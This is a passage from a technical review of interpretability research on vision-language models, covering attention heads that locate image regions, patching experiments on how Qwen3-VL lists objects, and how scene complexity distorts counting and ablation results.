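| Medium | 12,569 | 76.2% | 19.4% | 56.8 points |
| Small | 1,986 | 61.7% | 18.6% | 43.1 points |
| All | 23,452 | 76.5% | 25.9% | 50.6 points |

Gandikota and Bau conclude that redirection works best for large objects, but the gain over random heads is greatest for medium objects. A large object is often the main subject of the photograph, so a model may name it wherever its heads attend. Results without intervention would show how often this happens, but the study does not report them. The judge was also given the target object, which could make it more lenient than the judge for the comic strips. The row for small objects covers only about a fifth of them, because the study left out boxes of less than 750 pixels. Still, these problems do not easily explain a difference of 50.6 points, and the heads evidently do more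 than find comic panels.

### Other ways to choose heads

The gaze score is one of several methods for finding heads that use the image. Image Heads come from MaskCD, a method by Deng and Yang (2025) for reducing hallucinations. As Gandikota and Bau describe it, MaskCD adds up each head's attention to the image in a single run and selects heads whose total is far above what is usual for their layer. It then blocks these heads' attention to the image to produce a worse prediction, which it subtracts from the normal one.

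Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, look for attention that is concentrated in one place. They take heads that attend strongly to the image, mark the patches with above-average attention and group neighbouring patches into connected areas $C_1, \dots, C_N$. The spatial entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(C_i)\,\log P(C_i), \qquad P(C_i) = \frac{|C_i|}{\sum_{n}|C_n|}$$

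If all the marked patches form one area, *H* is 0. If they form three areas of equal size, it is log 3, or about 1.1. Localization Heads are the heads whose *H* is most often among the ten lowest over 1,000 images. A head that always attends to the same corner would also have low entropy, so Kang and colleagues checked whether the heads attend to the right objects by comparing their attention with the objects' true outlines. The higher-ranked heads tended to match the outlines better.

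Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, use a score similar to the gaze score. They ask a model to write the coordinates of a box around an object, such as "the man on the left", and measure each head's total attention to that object while the model writes. They call the highest-scoring heads Visual Retrieval Heads. Measuring attention from the output matters. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the top 20 heads lowered accuracy from 91.3 to 20.4 per cent, but only to 51.1 per cent when they chose the heads by attention from the prompt instead.

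Head Pursuit, a method by Basile and colleagues, selects heads by their output rather than their attention. To find the heads for a topic, such as colours, it measures how much of the variation in each head's output is explained by the vectors for a list of words on that topic. Basile and colleagues tested it on captioning in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, using lists of words for colours, feelings and quantities. The heads it finds may strongly affect a caption's wording even if their attention never follows an object.

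### Why the lists of heads differ

Gandikota and Bau compared the top 100 gaze heads in Qwen3-VL-8B with the top 100 Image Heads and the top 100 Localization Heads. The three lists contain 211 different heads, and only 13 are on all three. Of the 100 gaze heads, 43 are also on the Image Heads list and 26 are also on the Localization Heads list. The Image Heads and Localization Heads lists have 33 heads in common.

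This is still much more overlap than chance would produce. Two random sets of 100 would share about nine heads, and three would share about one. But the top ten gaze heads share only one head with the top ten Localization Heads and none with the top ten Image Heads.

Part of the difference follows from the definitions. A head that always attends to the whole image can be an Image Head but can't have a very high gaze score. Image Heads also stand out from the other heads in their layer, so even a layer in which most heads attend little to the image can contain some. Gaze heads cluster in the layers with the most attention to the right panel.

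The difference between gaze heads and Localization Heads may also come from how Gandikota and Bau adapted the method for finding the latter. They averaged each head's attention over all six questions and 500 strips before calculating the entropy. A head whose attention moves to whichever panel the question names would then appear to attend to the whole strip, and its average map could break up into several areas. Kang and colleagues calculate the entropy for each image separately, which would not penalise such a head. The adapted version therefore tends to exclude the heads that the gaze score is designed to find.

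The next table shows how often redirection succeeded with each list, using the question about the main event.

| Heads redirected | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze heads | 45.3% | 83.1% |
| Image Heads | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Localization Heads, as adapted | 24.3% | 60.2% |
| Random heads | 9.8% | 14.6% |

The gaze score is clearly the best way to choose ten heads. With 100 heads, Image Heads come within about 14 points of those chosen by gaze score, so heavy attention to the image is also a good guide to which heads can control a description. But 43 of these Image Heads are also gaze heads, and they may account for most of the effect. Redirecting only the other 57 would show whether heads that do not follow the question can control the description equally well.

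No published work compares the gaze heads with the Visual Retrieval Heads, but the similar scores suggest that the two sets should overlap. Of the top 20 Visual Retrieval Heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, 14 are in layers 20 to 28, where most gaze heads are, and the other six are in layers 17 to 19.

### Models in which redirection has little effect

Gandikota and Bau repeated the redirection in nine other models. The table shows each model's best result across the numbers of heads tested, alongside the result for the same number of randomly chosen heads.

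| Model | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 72.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 8.3% | 0.0% |

In InternVL3.5-8B, random heads did better than gaze heads in the tests with 10, 25 and 50 heads, so the success is less clear than the model's best result suggests. In Bunny-3B, the gaze heads never did better than chance, and stronger interventions often made the model refuse to answer.

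According to Gandikota and Bau, the last three models keep the vision encoder frozen while the language model learns to use images, whereas the more successful ones train the two together. They hypothesize that a frozen encoder produces image tokens that are too similar across regions for gaze heads to form. Bunny and Ovis use the same type of encoder, frozen in one and trained in the other, but they also differ in many other ways.

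Kang and colleagues' results are evidence against this explanation. They combined the attention maps of only three heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B and drew a box around the area the combined map highlighted. The box matched the right object in 87.2 per cent of cases on RefCOCO, a set of photographs with short phrases that each refer to one object. The image tokens in this model are evidently distinct enough for some heads to find the right region. The score for redirection may instead be low because these heads have little influence on the text.

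Image preprocessing could also contribute. LLaVA-1.5 takes square images, and its usual preprocessing would have cut off most of the comic strip, so Gandikota and Bau squeezed all six panels into a square, which left only four columns of image tokens per panel. This can't be the whole explanation, because InternVL3.5 had only two or three columns per panel and still reached 62.7 per cent.

A head can also attend to the right place even when the model answers incorrectly. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) examined head 10 in layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B, which Park and colleagues also list among their Visual Retrieval Heads. Given ten images, the head attended most to the relevant one in 83.2 per cent of cases, but the model answered a yes-or-no question about them correctly in only 67.6 per cent. Chance is about 10 per cent for the head and about 50 per cent for the answer, so the gap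 is even wider relative to chance.

### Does description need these heads?

Redirection shows that changing where the gaze heads attend is enough to change what the model describes while the rest of the model works normally. It does not show what would happen without those heads. Other heads also attend to the image, and the summary that Kaduri and colleagues found in the prompt may be enough for a general description. At full strength, redirection also makes the gaze heads take in far more of one panel than usual, so a head that contributes little to ordinary descriptions could have a large effect when redirected.

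Gandikota and Bau do not remove the heads' outputs or block the heads' access to the image, so they do not test whether the model needs these heads to describe the image. The table shows what each study does with the heads it selects.

| Heads | Intervention | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze heads | Redirects attention | Which region the model describes |
| Image Heads | Blocks attention to the image for a contrasting prediction | Hallucinations after subtracting that prediction |
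| Localization Heads | None, only reads their attention maps | Boxes and outlines around objects |
| Visual Retrieval Heads | Sets outputs to zero | Boxes and answers to questions |
| Head Pursuit | Reverses or amplifies outputs | Words in captions, among other tasks |

Park and colleagues give the clearest evidence that models need these heads. On RefCOCO, removing the top 20 Visual Retrieval Heads lowered the share of correct boxes from 86.2 to 7.5 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while removing 20 random heads left it at 86.1 per cent. The model still answered with boxes but put them in the wrong place, so it had not simply lost the ability to write. Removing Localization Heads did less harm in the same test. The Visual Retrieval Heads also mattered for seven sets of questions, one of them on counting. On multiple-choice questions about attributes such as colour, removing them lowered the accuracy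 of Qwen3-VL-8B from 74.8 to 51.0 per cent, while removing random heads lowered it only to 74.3 per cent.

Setting outputs to zero can overstate what a head contributes, and the description of the procedure does not mention matching the random heads by layer. More importantly, Park and colleagues did not test free descriptions. A model must find a bicycle to answer a question about its colour, but when describing the image freely, it can leave out the bicycle and write about whatever it still recognises.

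Basile and colleagues did test captions, but they reversed the sign of each chosen head's output instead of removing the head. If a head normally adds a vector *a* to the residual stream, removing it changes the stream by −*a* and reversing it changes the stream by −2*a*. A reversed colour head therefore suppresses colour words rather than just failing to promote them. With 16 heads reversed, words for colours, feelings or quantities almost disappeared from the captions, depending on the list used to choose the heads. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater".

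The captions kept more than 80 per cent of their score on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to captions written by people. The controls were ten random sets of heads with the same number in each layer, a stricter comparison than most studies make. Changing a few heads can therefore remove one kind of detail and leave the rest of a caption largely intact. For quantities, Basile and colleagues counted number and quantity words without checking whether they were right, so the experiment tests how often the model mentions quantities rather than whether it can count.

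To test directly whether the model needs its gaze heads, an experimenter could replace their outputs with averages over many strips while the model writes a free description. For comparison, the experimenter would do the same to Image Heads that are not gaze heads and to random heads from the same layers. If the model still described all six panels correctly, it would not need the gaze heads to produce the description, even though they can be used to control it. If it wrote fluent text that left out panels or mixed them up, and replacing the other heads' outputs had much less effect, that would be good evidence that the model needs its gaze heads to describe what it sees.

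## How a model lists several objects without repeating itself

To list objects, a model has to find each one exactly once, as in counting, move its attention from one to the next, as in describing, and stop after the last. At every step, it has to use the text it has already written to work out how far it has got. It can't keep a running record that it updates with each answer and passes to the next, because whatever a head computes at one token in layer 10 reaches later tokens only from layer 11 on. In a backbone of 36 layers, such a record could be passed on at most 36 times.

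*How VLMs Plan What's Next* traces how Qwen3-VL-8B does this on strips of panels, each containing a shape with a capital letter inside. The simple version has four panels and a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" In the list version, four of the six panels contain the shape being asked about, and the model writes their letters from left to right, separated by commas. Both prompts end with "Answer:", so the model starts its answer at the colon.

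### Pairs of runs that show what a patch copied

The researchers paired images that have the same four shapes in different orders and no letter in common. This invented pair follows their rules:

| Run | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Shape asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | circle, G | square, H | star, M | heart, N | heart |
| Target | star, B | heart, C | circle, E | square, F | star |

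Without intervention, the model answers B in the target run. Patching copies a value from the source run into the target run, and the model's new answer shows what kind of information that value carried.

| Answer | What the patch copied |
|---|---|
| B | Nothing that affects the answer |
| N | The source's finished answer |
| F | The location the source had settled on (panel 4) |
| C | The source's request (a heart), which the target run looks up in its own image |
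| E | The source's layout, in which the star is in panel 3 |

This design is more specific than a patch that can only change the answer from one number to another, because each kind of information leads to a different letter.

Copying the whole residual stream at the colon had almost no effect up to layer 20. At layer 24, it moved the answer to the source's location (F in the example) in 78.6 per cent of cases, and from layer 30 on it changed the answer to the source's letter in at least 95 per cent. The model evidently selects the location several layers before it retrieves the letter.

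### From the question to the letter

The location first appears at the word for the shape. When the researchers replaced the outputs of 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 at that word, the answer moved to the source's panel in 85.9 per cent of cases. Replacing the outputs of 16 random heads from the same layers moved it in at most 0.1 per cent. The researchers call the first group binding heads because they match a word to a region of the image. Replacing the queries of the eight strongest query heads mostly copied the request, and letting eight heads read the source's image keys mostly copied the layout. When the binding heads read the source's image values instead, 95.4 per cent of answers stayed the same. These heads therefore pass on the star's location, and the model reads the letter later.

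Another 16 heads, called relay heads, carry the location from the shape word to the colon. When their attention from the colon to the text was blocked, the model kept its right answer in only 7.8 per cent of cases, compared with 99.8 per cent when random heads were blocked. This is strong evidence that the model needs relay heads, but only for this task and model. In the list version, the model kept 66.8 per cent of its first answers under the same block, because there it can also match the question to the image directly at the colon. Blocking the 32B model's own relay heads changed none of its answers.

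The 8B model depends less on the binding heads than the 2B model does. Blocking these heads and two related ones from attending to the image at the shape word left 84.9 per cent of the 8B model's answers correct, compared with only 12.0 per cent after the equivalent block in the 2B model.

Finally, 32 gaze heads in layers 19 to 34 use the location to read the letter. Replacing their queries at the colon moved the answer to the source's panel in 74.0 per cent of cases, while replacing those of random heads never did. Blocking the gaze heads from the image still left 88.2 per cent of answers right, because the tokens between the shape word and the colon also read the letter. Either route is enough by itself, as in the OR gate described earlier, but blocking both left only 2.6 per cent of answers right.

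When the model answers with a word instead of a letter, 16 language heads determine the language of that word. In a task with coloured shapes and questions in four languages, replacing these heads' outputs changed the language of the answer in 95.3 per cent of cases and never changed the shape it named. Replacing the gaze heads' outputs changed the shape in 82.0 per cent of cases and never changed the language. The gaze heads' combined output decoded to the English or Chinese name of the shape, whatever the language of the question. So the Chinese number words that Che and colleagues found in the decoded outputs of heads in a related model may be normal for these models.

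### A place in the image instead of a number

After writing a letter and a comma, the model has to track which panels remain. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* tests three ways it could do this: by storing a count of the letters written, a set of finished panels, or a position up to which the list is complete. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last comma of a source run into the colon of a target run, one layer at a time. In the source run, the model had written two letters, from panels 2 and 4. In the target run, panels 1, 2, 3 and 6 had hearts, and the model had written nothing yet.

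| What the comma could hold | Panel the target should answer from | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Two letters written | 3 | 77.8–90.8% at layers 13–18 |
| Panels 2 and 4 finished | 1 | At most 1.2% at layers 20–21 |
| Finished up to panel 4 | 6 | 98.4% at layer 20, 97.6% at layer 21 |

At layers 20 and 21, the comma therefore holds a position marker, which the researchers call a cursor. The evidence that it holds a count in earlier layers is weaker, because a position marker would produce the same result. The target's first three hearts fill panels 1 to 3, and the source's first letter is in panel 2, so the model would reach panel 3 whether it skipped two hearts or started after panel 2. A count is still plausible, since Hasani and colleagues found that commas in text lists hold a running count.

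The binding heads also set the position marker. The researchers intervened at the last letter the model had written, giving these heads the keys from an image in which that letter was one panel further to the right. The next answer then skipped that panel in 84.2 per cent of cases, while the same change to random heads had no effect. The marker follows the panel rather than the letter. When the next matching panel contained the same letter as the last one, the model correctly wrote the letter again in 95.8 per cent of lists.

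The researchers also wrote the marker directly, without a source run, by adding two vectors to the residual stream at the colon. One vector makes the colon resemble a comma, and the other represents a particular panel. The list then started at the first match after that panel in 96 to 98 per cent of images. When they replaced the panel vector with a random one of the same size, this fell to between 9 and 63 per cent, depending on the panel.

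The marker is clearer in some models than in others. It appeared in 100 per cent of pairs in the 32B model, but in at most 53 per cent in the 4B model and 22 per cent in the 2B model. Three models from other families, InternVL3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Pixtral-12B, showed it in 86 to 94 per cent of pairs. Two others could not do the list task reliably enough to be tested.

### Choosing the next panel and stopping

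The researchers tested how the model chooses the next panel by writing the first letters for it in an unusual order and letting it continue. The table numbers the four matching panels from left to right.

| Already written | Where the next letter came from |
|---|---|
| Second | Third (92.8%) |
| Third | Fourth (64.4%) or second (34.4%) |
| Third, then first | Second (95.6%) |
| Second, then first | Third (87.2%) |

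The model usually takes the nearest unwritten match to the right of the last one and goes back if nothing remains there. A position marker alone cannot explain the last row. A marker at the first match would lead to the second, which the model correctly skips because it has already written it. When the comma could not attend to the letter from the second match, the model wrote that letter again in 52.8 per cent of cases. The model therefore also uses a record, stored at the earlier answers, of which panels are finished, even though the copied comma didn't behave like a set.

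The model makes this choice in layers 20 to 25, but no small set of heads is responsible for it. Setting up to 64 of the highest-ranked heads to zero left the next letter unchanged in 87.1 to 99.0 per cent of cases. A list of important heads would therefore leave out this step, even though the model needs it.

Whether the model stopped listing was easier to control. Replacing the outputs of 64 heads at the last letter made the model continue a finished list in every case and stop an unfinished one in 96.8 per cent of cases. Replacing the outputs of random heads had almost no effect.

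The model also makes most of its own mistakes when choosing a panel. On strips with ten panels and seven matches, it wrote 75.8 per cent of the lists without an error, and its most common error was to skip a match. Before a skip, the binding heads always attended most to the panel of the last written letter, as they should. But the gaze heads attended most to the correct next panel in only 25.4 per cent of cases, compared with 95.6 per cent before correct answers.

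### What a ranking by attention leaves out

Gandikota and Bau ranked the same model's heads by how much attention they pay from the end of the prompt to the panel in question. The next table shows how many heads from each new set are in their top 100.

| Heads found by patching | Number | In the published top 100 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding heads and two related heads | 18 | 3 | 1.6 |
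| Relay heads | 16 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Gaze heads | 32 | 23 | 2.8 |
| Language heads | 16 | 0 | 1.4 |

The last column assumes a random draw from the whole backbone, although most of the published heads are in layers 20 to 28. These layers have 288 heads, so even if all 100 published heads were there, 32 random heads from the same layers would include about 11 of them. The overlap for the gaze heads is still far above this stricter chance level, but the overlaps for the binding and relay heads are unremarkable.

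Measuring attention to the described region at the shape word might well identify the binding heads. In the list task, these heads direct 79.6 per cent of their image attention to the matching panels at that word, which comes before the position where Gandikota and Bau measured attention. Their conclusion that attention to the described region does not reveal the binding heads therefore goes slightly too far. A score measured at the shape word would still miss the relay heads, which take the location from text, and the language heads, which don't need to attend to any particular object.

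Patching also identified a more effective set of heads for reading the letter. Replacing the queries of the 32 new gaze heads moved the answer in 74.0 per cent of cases, against 64.2 per cent for the published 100. Part of this difference could come from choosing the new heads on the task used to test them. When the researchers recalculated the attention ranking on their own task, its top 32 heads reached 63.3 per cent. This comparison still favours patching, which selects heads for the effect that the test measures, although the test used new images.

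The study also stopped the published heads from attending to the image, a test Gandikota and Bau did not run. With the top 100 blocked at the colon, the model lost only 1.4 per cent of its answers. It evidently does not need these heads at that point to name a single letter, as information about the letter may already have reached earlier tokens. A detailed description requires much more information from the image and might depend on the heads more.

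### Records of place in other models

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found a similar division of work in the older Qwen2-VL-7B. They gave the model an image of coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, so it had to describe the missing object. Heads in layers 21 to 27 retrieved the object's colour and shape, after heads in layers 18 to 21 had computed its position. In a separate test, they swapped two objects' positions in the image keys, changing only the part of the keys that depends on position. In layers 21 to 28, this made the model name the other object's colour in 93 to 99 per cent of cases.

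A third set of heads, mostly in layers 15 to 17, attends from the words of the caption to the objects they describe. This resembles what the binding heads do at letters already written, and Assouel and colleagues also see it as how the model keeps track of which objects it has mentioned. The model keeps track less well when objects share colours and shapes. On grids of 16 objects, accuracy was 79 per cent with distinctive objects and 59 per cent with similar ones. Inserting the average internal state for the right position, taken from the images with distinctive objects, raised accuracy on similar objects to 70 per cent. Poor tracking of position thus seems to cause about half of the additional errors.

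In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied Molmo-7B, a model trained to write the coordinates of each object before giving a total. While the model writes an object's coordinates, its attention is on that object, and the match is closest in layer 19. They replaced the attention for one object with the attention for another and identified several "search heads" in this layer that control which coordinates come next. Removing these heads substantially harmed the model's performance.

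The replacements also show how Molmo keeps track of the objects it has counted:

- When its attention jumped ahead to a later object, it continued from there and left out the objects in between.
- When its attention jumped back to an earlier object, it did not start again from that point but resumed where it had left off.
- When the attention for two objects was exchanged, it continued after the earlier one from the furthest object it had already counted.

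Molmo, like Qwen3-VL, therefore tracks the objects it has listed by their place in the image, but it continues from the furthest one, while Qwen3-VL tends to continue from the latest. When the text already lists the third match and then the first, Qwen3-VL lists the second next. Molmo's use of place is also less surprising, because its text contains the coordinates of every object it has counted, whereas Qwen3-VL writes only letters and has to find each letter in the image again.

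### Does a one-token count use the same steps?

A model that answers "How many stars are there?" with a one-token number has no earlier answers from which to set a position marker, so the marker cannot explain that count. If the model counts one object after another at all, it must do so across layers or image tokens, as in the running count that Hasani and colleagues describe.

The binding heads could still contribute to counting. At the shape word, they mark all the matching panels about equally strongly, and a probe on their combined output was 97.7 per cent accurate at telling whether a given panel matched. Adding up these marks would give the number of stars, but the strip experiments had the model list objects, so they did not test counting. Che and colleagues found that the question's wording had almost no effect on the count, but their images contained only dots, so the question did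 not have to specify which objects to count. One could test the idea by patching the binding heads at the word "stars" between two images with the same number of shapes but different numbers of stars.

Haputhanthri and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images with at most ten objects, one to give the total directly and the other to point to the objects first. On images with 11 to 15 objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0 per cent, while the pointing version still did well. They conclude that the direct version had exploited regularities in the training images and had not learned to count.

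Two features of the training complicate this comparison. The direct version was trained only on totals up to ten, so it may just have learned to avoid larger numbers. The pointing version numbered its coordinates, writing "x6" and "y6" for the sixth object, so it could copy the last index as its total. This could explain why it did better than the pointing model of Alghisi and colleagues, which often listed the right number of points and then gave the wrong total. Training on pointing clearly helps a model visit each object once, but here the numbered coordinates kept a running count in the text.

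### Tests on photographs

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* also tests the same heads on photographs from COCO. In the simpler test, the researchers drew the four lettered shapes over a photograph. Replacing the binding heads' outputs moved the answer to the source's panel in 96.7 per cent of cases, more often than on the blank strips. The heads therefore still work against a detailed background. However, the shapes were white with black outlines and stood out clearly, and the model answered every question correctly without intervention.

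The more natural test uses questions such as "What animals are in this image?", which the model can answer with several kinds of object. At the comma, the gaze heads attended more to the next object than to the one just named in 83.6 per cent of lists, against about half by chance. When the comma could not attend to the word just written, the model named the same object again in 79.6 per cent. With photographs too, the model evidently needs its earlier text to avoid repeating itself.

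These results do not establish that the model tracks its progress through a photograph by location. On the strips, the researchers could put the same letter in two panels and show that the model tracks the panel. In the photographs, the model names each category only once, so it could avoid repetition by remembering the words it has used. Three dogs are listed as a single item, so the test also does not show whether the model can keep similar objects apart, as it must when counting them. The results cover only the step from the first item to the second, in the 64.4 per cent of images where the first two items were different labelled categories and a few technical conditions held.

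It is also harder to remove information about an object in scenes without panels. When the shapes were scattered over a blank canvas, the researchers blocked all the text that followed from attending to the image tokens around one shape, but the model still named that shape's letter in every case. When they blocked every token closer to that shape than to any other, the model still named the letter in 84.2 per cent of cases. The encoder had spread the information across the image, so blocking attention to an object's box in a photograph may leave much of the information about the object available.

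## Scene complexity and why it distorts ablation results

Researchers found most of the heads described so far using images of dots, plain shapes and comic panels. A next step is to ablate the same heads on busier images and check whether performance drops more. The size of the drop depends partly on how well the model did before the ablation, and a complex scene usually differs from a simple one in several ways at once, so a larger drop doesn't by itself show that the heads specialise in complex scenes.

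### What makes a scene complex

| Component | One way to vary it | What may change along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | Add dots to a fixed layout | Total dark area, spacing |
| Variety of objects | Replace some circles with squares | Number of totals the question asks for |
| Size and overlap | Enlarge the objects or push them together | How much of each object is visible |
| Background texture | Put stripes behind the same dots | What could pass for an object |
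| Length of the description | Ask about one object or about all of them | Number of statements that can be wrong |

These components can cause failures in different parts of the model. An object much smaller than an image token may be lost before it reaches the backbone. When there are many objects, the failure seems to happen later, because Pang and colleagues could still read the quantity from the vision encoder's vectors at counts beyond the training range, where the model's answers failed. An ablation in the backbone could therefore have quite different effects on two sets of images that are equally hard.

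Overlap can change the task. In *CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025), an obstacle covers part of a regular pattern, and the model has to count every object, including the hidden ones, by working out how the pattern continues. If removing a head lowers the score on this test, the head may help the model continue patterns rather than count.

### Images that look simple can be hard

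Che and colleagues compared dots with coloured polygons and with photorealistic images of animals, cars and people. Each image contains one to ten objects.

| Model | Dots | Polygons | Realistic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.12% | 53.74% | 73.48% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.22% | 70.34% | 88.79% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24.07% | 33.30% | 54.27% |

Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.5 did best on the images that look most complex. Qwen2.5-VL did about equally well on dots and realistic images. Its scores differed by 2.6 points, which is within chance variation with only 180 realistic images. Che and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' training data.

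Size could also explain part of it. The dots are 8 pixels across and the polygons about 16, on a canvas of 336 by 336 pixels, while the realistic images are 1,024 by 1,024. At its usual settings, Qwen2.5-VL would turn a realistic image into well over a thousand image tokens, compared with 144 for a dot image. LLaVA-1.5 scales all images to the same size, so larger images produce no extra tokens, but an animal in a generated photograph still fills far more of the picture than a dot does. Besides differing from the dots in shape and colour, a randomly placed polygon can straddle several image tokens, which a dot never does.

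Which images are harder also depends on the measure. Qwen2.5-VL is less accurate on polygons than on realistic images, but its root mean square error is higher on the realistic images (2.13 against 1.75), so its mistakes there are rarer but larger. Difficulty varies just as much between sets of real images. Qwen3-VL-8B counted correctly in 87.98 per cent of cases on CountBenchQA and 58.75 per cent on PixMo-Count.

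Newer models count far better, though not all of them do. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models on black shapes, mostly discs, and on two sets of photographs. The last column of the table gives the highest number of discs up to which each model stayed at least 80 per cent accurate.

| Model | Discs (up to 60) | Photographs (8–80 objects) | Photographs (2–10 objects) | Range at 80% accuracy |
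|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 52% | 88.9% | 150 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 51% | 92.2% | 150 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 24% | 74.4% | 20 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54% | 14% | 58.9% | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52% | 11% | 62.2% | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 12% | 66.7% | 7 |

The two Gemini models did better on up to 60 discs than on photographs with at most ten objects, while the other four did better on the photographs. An experimenter therefore can't label a set of images "easy" without testing the model on it. The ranges are also rough, with a 95 per cent interval of 50 to 200 discs for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models whose heads researchers can edit are mostly open ones such as Qwen3-VL-8B, which reach their limit at about six discs, so a modest increase in the number of discs takes them from near-perfect answers to frequent mistakes.

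### Several kinds of shape in one image

In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how counting accuracy changes with the number of kinds of object in an image. They showed eight models same-sized, non-overlapping triangles, squares and circles on a white background. Each image had one, two or three kinds of shape, and the models had to count each kind separately. Averaged over the models, 45 per cent of the counts were correct with one kind, 40 per cent with two and 31 per cent with three. The best model, listed as Qwen2.5 72B, fell from 60 to 45 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 58 to 30 per cent.

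Guo and colleagues conclude that models count reliably with one kind of shape and fail when kinds are combined. But the best model's accuracy of 60 per cent is hardly reliable, and the experiment changed more than the number of kinds. Each kind could appear up to 20 times, so if all totals were equally common, images with three kinds averaged 31.5 shapes and images with one kind averaged 10.5. The larger number of objects alone could have caused the decline. The model also had to write three numbers instead of one. *SITUATE* (2026), a paper on another artificial counting dataset, notes that Guo and colleagues did not publish their images, so others can't simply compare the ones with equal totals.

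Varied shapes can make counting easier or harder, depending on the model. When the shapes had random colours, GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V became more accurate, perhaps because the shapes were easier to tell apart, while Ernie 4.5 and Qwen2.5 72B became less accurate. Varying their size mostly had less effect.

Guo and colleagues also tried asking the models to count the objects in the left half of the image first and then those in the right. They report that this usually lowered accuracy, but the "original" scores in their comparison come from images with a single kind of shape. If they used the new prompt on all the images, its scores should be compared with the overall scores instead. By that comparison, the prompt helped three models (GPT-4o rose from 35 to 43 per cent) and made almost no difference to two others.

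### Changing one feature at a time

Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, controlled the images more tightly. They began with 50 images, each showing up to 50 black circles on white. They then kept the objects in place and changed only their colour, shape or texture, or the colour or texture of the background. They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3-9B and Kimi-VL-A3B, and measured relative error, which is the absolute difference between the model's count and the true count, divided by the true count.

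Counting error increased sharply with the number of objects. On plain coloured backgrounds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's relative error rose from 0.039 with fewer than ten objects to 0.451 with 40 to 50. An error of 0.451 means miscounting 45 objects by about 20. Kimi's error rose from 0.020 to 0.201.

Textured backgrounds also raised the error, but much of the increase came from how the question was worded. The table compares a general request to count the "distinct objects" with a request that names the objects' colour.

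| Background | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, general | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, colour named | Kimi, general | Kimi, colour named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.154 | 0.129 | 0.079 | 0.075 |
| Noise | 0.234 | 0.120 | 0.086 | 0.071 |
| Checkerboard | 0.832 | 0.232 | 0.432 | 0.113 |
| Vertical stripes | 0.695 | 0.210 | 0.773 | 0.062 |
| Bubbles | 0.888 | 0.264 | 0.845 | 0.204 |

On vertical stripes, naming the colour reduced Kimi's error from 0.773 to 0.062, below its error on plain blue. The stripes evidently did not stop it from detecting the circles. It may have counted the stripes as objects, which is a reasonable reading of a vague question. Sengupta and colleagues make the same point about the bubbles, which all the models tended to count. In an ablation study that used striped backgrounds and the general question, researchers could mistake heads that determine what counts as an object for heads that separate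 objects from clutter.

Changes to the objects had uneven effects. When the question named the colour, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error was between 0.097 and 0.170 for objects in a single colour, 0.362 for objects in several colours and 0.652 for cross-hatched objects. Cross-hatching was the hardest object texture for all four models. (For the 32B model, six of the errors for textured backgrounds reappear unchanged for textured objects, so at least some of those entries are probably copying mistakes.)

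More detailed questions did not always help. With textured objects, a question that named their pattern, colour and shape lowered every model's accuracy by 4 to 11 points compared with the general question. Sengupta and colleagues describe this as a "cognitive sink", in which the extra detail uses up attention that the model needs for counting. Their attention maps fit this idea but do not test it. The models may instead have failed to identify which objects a phrase such as "zigzag pattern" referred to.

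On coloured backgrounds with ten or more objects, the version of Qwen3-VL trained to reason at length before answering produced a readable number for only 85 of 720 images. Its relative error of 0.114 looks respectable because it excludes the other 635 images. An ablation that stopped a model from giving readable answers for the hardest images could lower the model's measured error in the same way, so studies should report the share of unreadable answers at each level of scene complexity.

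### One effect, two different losses

Suppose an experimenter has separated all these components and finds that removing a head set costs more accuracy in hard scenes. The heads could still do exactly the same work in both. Let the margin *m* be the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. The model is right when *m* is above zero. If the margins in a set of images follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and spread (standard deviation) 1, and an ablation lowers every margin by $d$, then

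$$\text{accuracy before} = \Phi(\mu), \qquad \text{accuracy after} = \Phi(\mu - d)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next table shows what happens when the ablation lowers every margin by 1.

| Scenes | Mean margin | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 14 points |
| Hard | 0.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 38 points |
| Very hard | −1.5 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 6 points |

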